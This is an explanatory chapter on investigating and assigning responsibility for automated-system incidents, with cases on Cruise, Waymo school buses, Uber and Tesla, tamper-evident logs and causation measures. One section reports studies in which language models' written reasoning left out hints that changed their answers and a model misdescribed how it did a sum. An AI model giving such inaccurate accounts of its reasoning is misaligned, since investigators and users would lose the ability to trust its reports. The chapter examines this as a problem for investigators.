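IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2022, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check. Winfield led the group that wrote it. The levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Separate scales show differences that a single overall score would hide. For example, a care robot might score well for users because it can explain its last action in plain words, but badly for investigators because it stores nothing.

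### Detecting changes to a log

The EU vehicle rule requires protection against manipulation but leaves the method to the manufacturer. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any record into a short code, and each new code also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record and $h_{i-1}$ is the code before it. For a toy version, multiply the previous code by 31, add the new record and keep the last three digits. Starting from 1, a car that logs speeds of 25, 0 and 7 gets these codes:

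| Speed logged | Code | Code if someone changes 25 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 056 | 051 |
| 0 | 736 | 581 |
| 7 | 823 | 018 |

Changing the first speed alters every later code, so an inspector who recalculates the chain will notice the change. Unlike the toy version, real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make it impractical to find a different record that gives the same code.

A company that controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate all the codes after it. To prevent this, the car can send its latest code to an outside body, such as a regulator, every minute. The company could then rewrite at most the last minute unnoticed. The outside body receives only the codes, so it learns nothing about the passengers. But a hash chain can't show that a sensor was accurate or that the software logged everything it should have, and it doesn't ensure that a company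 will hand over the log.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all this. When its staff met regulators the next day, they played the video but didn't mention the dragging. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA left it out too. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the full video clearly, and that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

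The consequences came from several authorities:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required further reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution.

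The fines total about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A rule requiring the original data to be sent straight to regulators after any injury might have changed the initial disclosure, because regulators wouldn't have had to rely on a video call. A better recorder would have made no difference to that disclosure. Crash data were also disputed in a Florida trial over a fatal Tesla crash.

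### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

Robotaxi logs can reveal that a passenger visited a clinic, and the images show bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. The EU rule addresses part of this privacy problem. When investigators download automated-driving data together with crash-recorder data, the download leaves out the date, time and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. It gives the timing of each event only in seconds from the crash trigger. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the UN template would make some data, including location, available on the car's infotainment screen, where other users of the car might see it.

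The carmakers' group also fears that DSSAD data, safety cases and incident reports would together give opponents in American lawsuits extensive evidence. This is a weak argument for recording less, because injured people need evidence too. The group has a better case for protecting companies' internal safety analyses, since engineers may write less candidly if a lawyer can quote them as an admission. Aviation offers a partial model. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil damages claims, but the underlying facts remain available. Where records contain trade secrets, investigators should still have access, on confidential terms.

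Suppliers worry about cost. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European suppliers' association, warns that storing non-essential data could needlessly inflate cloud bills and complicate vehicle design. Whether it would depends on how much of the day a car has to keep. Take a car with eight cameras that each save ten images a second, at half a megabyte per image, and assume that storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. For a fleet of 3,000 cars working 16 hours a day, with six months' retention:

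| What the company keeps | Data per car per day | Monthly storage bill for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.3 terabytes | About $25 million |
| Ten 14-second clips a day | 5.6 gigabytes | About $60,000 |

Although the inputs are invented, the cost gap is so wide that cost is a good argument against continuous recording but not against the UN's clips. The car saves a clip only if it detects an event, so a cheap compromise is to keep everything for a day or two and let staff, police or an injured person request a copy before the car deletes the recording.

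### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

A language model's explanation of its answer is not a reliable record of how it produced that answer, because the model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by producing words that fit. If an investigator asks for an explanation the next day in a new conversation, the model has no access to the original calculation and can only generate a plausible reason.

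Even reasoning written before the answer can leave out what influenced it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account isn't necessarily honest. Both models are now well out of date, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

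Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

Investigators can still use an explanation to decide what to test. ChatGPT Health's answers on diabetic ketoacidosis described normal potassium as reassuring, which may or may not have been why it chose a less urgent level. An investigator with the original model version could run the case 100 times with the potassium result and 100 times without it. If the software recommended the emergency department 70 times with the result and 95 times without it, the result affected the decision. If the two counts were about the same, the explanation was probably wrong about the potassium result, at least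 in this case.

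## Finding the causes of an incident

Rerunning a decision with one detail changed, as with the potassium result, is also a central part of investigating an incident. A full investigation has four steps:

1. Build a timeline from the records.
2. Replay the decision with one factor changed, and see whether the outcome changes.
3. Map who or what should have prevented the outcome, and find out why they didn't.
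4. Test proposed fixes on the incident itself and on others like it.

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses dozens of times in 2025 and 2026. US states generally require drivers to wait while a bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt. The incidents are a good test of the method because they look alike but seem to have had different causes.

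### Building the timeline

The best-documented case happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence, based partly on video:

1. A westbound school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
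2. An empty eastbound Waymo car stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

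This preliminary account shows that the wrong answer came before the car moved, but the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, its formal conclusion about why an event happened. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The published timeline also leaves out what the agent could see and whether the car's software had recognised the flashing lights. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo about earlier incidents, shows what a fuller timeline needs. For each incident, NHTSA demanded video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it, and video of any remote assistance. It also asked for a synchronised display of the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do.

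### Replaying the decision

Waymo had recalled its software a month before the January incident. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then moved off before its signals had ended. Waymo traced this to an existing rule that the car should avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses, and a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The new method arrived with a release dated 20 August 2025. With it, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

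Replays can check an explanation like this. An engineer feeds the recorded sensor data back into the software, first with nothing changed, to confirm that the replay reproduces the original decision. The engineer then changes one factor at a time. The results below are invented, but they show the pattern that Waymo's account predicts:

| Prediction method | Rule against blocking buses | Early departures in 100 replays |
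|---|---|---|
| New | On | 40 |
| Old | On | 0 |
| New | Off | 0 |
| Old | Off | 0 |

Either change prevents the early departures, so the new prediction method and the rule caused them in combination. Someone who tested only the prediction method might have called it the root cause and overlooked the rule, which could cause trouble again after a later update. Waymo fixed the problem by changing the rule so that avoiding a blockage no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus.

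A recording is enough to show whether the car moves off but, as in shadow running, it does not show how other traffic would have reacted. The engineer needs a simulator to find out whether a car that stayed put would have been hit from behind.

For the January incident, investigators could change the agent's "No" to "Yes" in a replay and see whether the car waits. Replaying the agent's decision is harder, because a person who knows the outcome can't make the decision afresh. Investigators could instead show 50 other agents the same video and ask the same question. If 20 of them also answered "No", the view or the question would be a more likely cause than one person's carelessness. The question may also be at fault because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" doesn't show which part the agent was answering.

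### When two causes would each have been enough

Replays that change one factor apply what lawyers and philosophers call the "but for" test. A factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for that factor. The test works when an accident needs several things to go wrong together. Suppose a tank overflows because the controller keeps filling it ($C$) and the safety system fails to close the inlet ($F$):

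$$\text{overflow} = C \text{ and } F$$

Without either fault there is no overflow, so both pass the test.

Now suppose the tank has two inlet valves, both stick open ($A$ and $B$), and either would have flooded it alone:

$$\text{overflow} = A \text{ or } B$$

If only one of valves $A$ and $B$ had closed, the tank would still have overflowed because of the other. Under the "but for" test, neither valve caused the flood, which is absurd.

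The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that avoids this result. In simplified form, a factor is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- There is some set of changes to other factors that would make the outcome depend on this one. Those changes alone, with this factor left as it was, must not prevent the outcome.
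- The factor contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

For valve $A$, the change is to close valve $B$. The tank still overflows, but now only because of $A$, so $A$ is a cause. By the same reasoning, $B$ is also a cause.

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how close a factor came to being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

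where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. In the first overflow, $k = 0$ for each fault, so both have a degree of 1. In the second, $k = 1$ and each valve has a degree of 1/2. With three stuck valves it would be 1/3 each.

If a replay of the January incident shows that the car would have waited after a "Yes", the agent's answer has a degree of 1, and so does the design choice to let a "No" send the car forward. If a separate fault would have made the car go anyway, the answer's degree falls to 1/2. Investigators who change only one factor at a time could then wrongly rule out the agent's answer as a cause, so they should also try changing factors in pairs.

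Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. In the first overflow, they add up to 2. They can also fall simply because more people took part. Suppose a software release needs approval from six of 11 reviewers, and all 11 approve a dangerous version. Five others would have to change their votes before any one reviewer's vote could change the outcome, so each reviewer has a degree of 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5, each of the six approvers would have had a degree of 1 for the same conduct.

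The measure also ignores what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect, averaged over the situations $s$ that the person thought possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\, r(s)$$

A remote agent might see a clear picture of a bus that looks parked and reasonably put the chance of active signals at 1%. Another might see a blurred picture and put the chance at 30%, but still answer "No". If the signals are active and the answer is decisive, both agents have a responsibility of 1, but the first has a blame of 0.01 and the second 0.3. These scores don't account for whether the second agent had a duty to ask for a better picture, which is part of legal fault.

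### Mapping who was meant to control what

Investigators need a list of factors to change in replays, and those who look only at the car and the agent will miss the decisions that put them in that position. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to widen the search. It treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations each have to enforce certain limits and rely on feedback to know whether they are succeeding. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which is possible even if every component works as designed.

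CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the model to a past event. The investigator identifies the harm and the safety limit that failed, draws the control structure, and examines each controller in it. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, this examination covers the controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances, and any mistaken beliefs behind those actions. The investigator then looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback, and recommends improvements.

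The course's example is Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The NTSB's probable cause was that the pilots failed to use the available cues to check where they were. The CAST analysis, by a Comair pilot, asked why their mistake had seemed reasonable to them:

- Construction had changed the taxi route, and the pilots' chart didn't show the change.
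- The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline left it out of the flight papers.
- The airline had no procedure for comparing the compass heading with the runway.
- One tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar. Managers had asked for two, but only verbally.

Retraining the pilots would have left all four problems in place for the next crew. A similar map of the January incident in Austin might begin like this:

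| Controller | Its job | What happened | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's software | Wait until the bus's signals end | Stopped, asked for help, then drove on | Whether it had detected the signals itself |
| Remote agent | Answer the car correctly | Answered "No" | What the agent could see |
| Waymo's safety staff | Find and repair dangerous behaviour | Finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025 | Whether they tested the repair with a wrong answer from an agent |
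| School district | Get children on and off buses safely | Recorded violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school times | How quickly its reports reached Waymo's engineers |
| NHTSA | Get dangerous defects repaired | Opened an investigation in October 2025 | How it will judge the repair |

CAST can produce a long, unranked list of contributing factors, and two teams using it may explain the same event differently. A search for one root cause is quicker, and sometimes speed matters more, although correcting one mechanism leaves the others in place. Waymo's engineers identified the fault behind the recall in October and began installing a correction on 5 November, long before a full analysis could have finished.

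### Similar incidents, different causes

The recall describes cars that moved off because their software misjudged the situation. In the January incident, the car had the repaired software and moved after a person gave it wrong information. The NTSB hasn't ruled out that the repaired fault played a part, but preventing people from giving the car wrong information would require a different repair.

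An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 may have had a third cause. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side. Waymo told reporters that the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign from its angle. Waymo's recall report lists an event on the same date in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. The two accounts may describe the same event, but the details don't quite match, so an investigator would need the location and vehicle number before treating them as one.

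Dates can also rule out a cause. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The fault addressed by the recall first appeared with the August software, so it can't have caused any earlier violations.

### Checking whether the repair worked

The violations continued after the repair. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on behalf of NHTSA that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November. The count had risen to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

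On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

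The fact that most incidents came later is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. These invented figures show how a repair could succeed completely and still leave most of the violations on the wrong side of the date:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with stopped buses | 10,000 | 60,000 |
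| Violations caused by the repaired fault | 15 | 0 |
| Violations with other causes | 5 | 30 |
| All violations per 10,000 encounters | 20 | 5 |

Here 60% of violations follow the repair, although the rate has fallen by three quarters. The repair removed one fault and left the other causes just as common as before. To distinguish this from a failed repair, NHTSA needs the number of encounters and a cause for each violation. It asked Waymo for both in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential, so the public can't do the calculation.

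Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it. Koopman points out that Austin's reports exist mainly because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The five human drivers who passed the bus in January don't settle that comparison, because calculating a rate also requires counting the drivers who stopped.

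A test of a repair should start with the recorded incidents and then vary them. For school buses, the tester could change the direction of approach, hide the lights behind another vehicle, or have the remote agent give a wrong answer. The test should also cover the situations the old rule was meant to handle, such as a car that has to move out of the way of a fire engine. By the $3/n$ bound, the tester would need about 6,000 encounters without a violation to show that violations occur in fewer than one in 2,000, and those encounters would have to resemble the ones in which the cars had failed.

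Keeping the cars away from school buses protects children even before the causes are known. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to Koopman, who adds that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. A temporary pause on school days seems a small burden when a company has already announced one repair and the violations have continued.

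### An overdose in a hospital

Clinical investigations can follow the same steps. In 2013 a 16-year-old patient at a children's hospital in San Francisco received 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, had a seizure and survived. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, which runs the hospital, reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015):

1. A doctor meant to order 160 milligrams. The ordering software was set to milligrams per kilogram, so it multiplied the dose by the boy's weight of 38.6 kg.
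2. The software displayed an overdose alert, and the doctor dismissed it.
3. A pharmacist dismissed another alert and approved the order.
4. A robot packed the tablets.
5. The nurse thought the number was strange, but the bar-code system confirmed that it matched the order, and she gave the tablets.

A different action by the doctor, the pharmacist or the nurse would have prevented the overdose, so each person's action passes the "but for" test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. Since these scores are all equal, the circumstances are more useful for deciding what to repair. Pharmacists at the hospital were seeing alerts on nearly half of all medication orders, and the bar-code check tested only whether the tablets matched the order, not whether the dose was sensible. A replay should therefore test software that blocks extreme doses outright, and count how many legitimate orders it would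 also block.

CAST can also analyze harm that shows up only across a group of patients. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) demonstrated this with published facts about a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. The program automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to a doctor. Walsh and Schulker found that its engineers had chosen cost, a poor stand-in for medical need, that administrators had approved a model they couldn't inspect, and that doctors had trusted the model or shared its bias. None of these groups received feedback on whether the program was choosing the sickest patients.

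Their recommendations include changing the prediction target, publishing results for each group, and leaving more of the decision to doctors, though they caution that the last would work only if the doctors didn't have the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that changing the prediction target, the simple root-cause repair, removed most of the bias in this case. The wider analysis is more useful for explaining why the hospitals hadn't noticed the problem themselves.

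### The medical algorithmic audit

Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed a more specialised method, the medical algorithmic audit, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in 2022. It looks for the ways in which a clinical algorithm can fail, ideally before anyone is hurt. The auditors define the clinical task and the harm that errors could cause, map the parts of the system that could produce those errors, and collect the relevant documents, data and past results. They rank the possible failures by risk and then test for them in three ways:

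- **Exploratory error analysis** examines the cases the algorithm got wrong and looks for something they have in common.
- **Subgroup testing** measures errors separately for groups defined by, for example, age, type of scanner or type of disease.
- **Adversarial testing** alters the inputs to find out what makes the algorithm fail.

Finally, the auditors decide whether to use the algorithm, restrict it or change it, and plan when to audit it again. Liu and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share this work, because the hospital sees the patients and the developer understands the model.

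Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the approach on software that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The software was very accurate overall, but it made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The alert threshold chosen at the original hospital also gave a different balance of errors elsewhere. A hospital could reset the threshold using its own X-rays and have a radiologist read every image that shows abnormal bone.

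### What would have happened without the software

An audit can show that an algorithm tends to miss a certain kind of case, but not that a particular miss harmed a particular patient. The cause of harm in the overdose was unusually clear because the drug itself did the damage. If triage software wrongly sends home a patient who then dies of their illness, they might have died even with immediate treatment.

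Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain infection die if doctors treat them at once, and 15% die if treatment starts a day late. Of every 15 deaths after a delay, about ten would have happened anyway. For a patient who died after a delay, the chance that prompt treatment would have prevented the death is

$$\frac{0.15 - 0.10}{0.15} \approx 33\%$$

This assumes that the delay never saves anyone. It is also an average, and the figure for one patient could be much higher or lower.

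Each step from the software's rating to the patient's treatment adds more uncertainty. Suppose replays show that the software would have rated this patient as urgent 90% of the time if a nurse had entered the correct oxygen level. Suppose also that clinicians act on 70% of such ratings, and that acting on this one would have had a 33% chance of saving the patient. The chance that a correct entry would have saved the patient is then about 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.33 ≈ 21%. An investigator can measure the first number by rerunning the software, but the second depends on how busy the department was that night, and the third depends on the course of the illness, which nobody can rerun.

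Comparing groups of patients avoids part of this problem. If software raises an alert at a risk score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are probably about equally ill, but only those at 61 get the alert. If 8% of patients at 59 die and 6% of those at 61, the alert probably prevents about two deaths per 100 patients near the threshold, provided there are enough patients to rule out chance and nothing else changes at 60. The comparison can't identify which patients would have died without the alert.

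## Who answers for an automated decision

Knowing what caused an injury doesn't settle who should answer for it, partly because answering can mean five different things. People deserve moral blame if they acted badly given what they knew and could control. They may have a duty to explain what happened, or a duty to repair the fault, even if they deserve no blame. Legal liability means having to pay compensation, and criminal guilt means a court can punish them.

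When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company and a human driver were responsible in different ways. The driver, who hit her first and fled, probably deserves the most blame. Cruise owed regulators a full explanation and didn't give one. It repaired the fault by recalling the software on 950 cars, and it reportedly paid the pedestrian more than $8 million. The criminal case against Cruise concerned its false report rather than the injury.

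### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly answer. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its designer nor its operator could have predicted.
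3. For some of the harm it does, therefore, neither of them has the necessary knowledge and control.
4. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
5. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon chooses its own targets and kills civilians, the programmer may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the commanding officer didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

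The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict each result. Suppose a company offers triage software to a million people with emergencies, knowing that it misses one emergency in 1,000. The company can foresee about 1,000 missed emergencies, even though it can't predict whose they will be. This reply is weaker for a kind of failure that nobody foresaw. It also doesn't always establish blame, because taking a known risk can be justified if the alternative is worse.

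Others reply that people can share responsibility. An engineer may have chosen a poor training target, a manager may have cut the testing, and a hospital may have ignored complaints. Each deserves blame for their own part even if nobody controlled the whole. But many small, excusable mistakes can together cause a death even if nobody did anything seriously wrong.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility before anyone uses the machine. One objection is that volunteering for blame doesn't make someone blameworthy, just as a parent who offers to take the punishment for a child's theft doesn't become guilty of it. The suggestion works much better for the duties to explain, repair and pay, because people can take those on by agreement.

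Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps, and that no single remedy, such as more explainable software or new liability law, will close them all. The remedies in this table are illustrations:

| Gap | What is missing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame or punishment | Specific duties set before release |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain the decision to those it affected | Training, and software that staff can understand |
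| Public accountability | Officials who can explain it to the public | Records and independent inquiries |
| Active responsibility | Engineers and managers who feel obliged to prevent harm | Safety staff with the power to stop a release |

The culpability gap seems the least urgent of the four for cars, hospitals and industrial plants. An injured person needs money and an explanation, and the law can require a company to provide both even when nobody deserves blame.

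### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software was driving, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed. The NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one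 second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software drove.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and could have stopped in time if it had started braking at 6 m/s² within four seconds of first detecting the pedestrian. Vasquez, the safety driver, could also have prevented the death, but she had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and did little to check whether its drivers were paying attention.

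The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

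Vasquez isn't a perfect example of Elish's idea, because watching the road was her job and she wasn't doing it. But Uber designed a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, and only she faced criminal charges.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case concerned Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the person behind the wheel was legally the driver throughout. The verdict doesn't establish who is responsible for a crash when a car has no driver.

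The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane rural road in Key Largo. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the software continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

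McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattention. He often restored Autopilot by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

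The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. McGee testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking.

The plaintiffs and Tesla also fought over the crash data. After the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data that could help reconstruct what the car's software had detected and done. When the plaintiffs asked for it in 2023, Tesla said it couldn't find the package and concluded that the car had never sent one. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the package and discovered that Tesla had had a copy all along.

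The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved. Tesla called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent. The plaintiffs had the data three months before trial, so she only required Tesla to pay the costs it had caused. (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes a finding of "willful" violations to this case, but Electrek had previously reported that finding as a state judge's ruling in a different lawsuit.)

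A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until someone has worked out what happened. In the case the article covers, the plaintiffs recovered the data only because the police had kept the computer.

Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and misrepresentation but let the jury consider defective design and failure to warn. She wrote that McGee's carelessness did not by itself put all the responsibility on him, and pointed to his testimony that he had counted on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

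In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the total loss at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, against Tesla alone:

$$0.33 \times 129 + 200 \approx \$243 \text{ million}$$

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

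### The arguments on appeal

Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal Eleventh Circuit. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash by overriding the car's safety features, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. Tesla also said that it had warned drivers repeatedly, and that evidence about missing data, other accidents and Elon Musk's predictions had prejudiced the jury.

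Business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that a car able to brake for objects outside its lane would also brake for threats that aren't there, and that manufacturers will stop adding safety features if each one creates a duty to add more.

The plaintiffs argued at trial that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, monitored drivers better, and made the car warn the driver or brake in response to what it had detected. They also blamed Tesla's marketing for encouraging drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers' attention more effectively.

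The plaintiffs' experts weakened their side's case by conceding that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, though one of them, Mary Cummings, thought that a change Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have barred him from Autopilot that day. Tesla's argument about industry practice also has a weakness, because Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale from 2017, already worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. The argument is stronger for automatic braking, since Tesla's supporters say the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have avoided hitting the Tahoe.

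Punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that strict liability requires no fault, while Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct comparable to manslaughter. It adds that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a similar Autopilot case in 2025. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Tesla knew drivers were misusing the system and let them continue.

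If punitive damages survive, the size of the award depends partly on which figure the court multiplies. Florida's usual cap is three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million is below three times the total loss of $129 million, but well above three times Tesla's share. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to use Tesla's share if it doesn't throw out the verdict. These are some of the possible results, in millions of dollars:

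| Result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Tesla wins on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The court could also order a new trial. Few such cases get this far, and Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

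### Fault, defect or a named company

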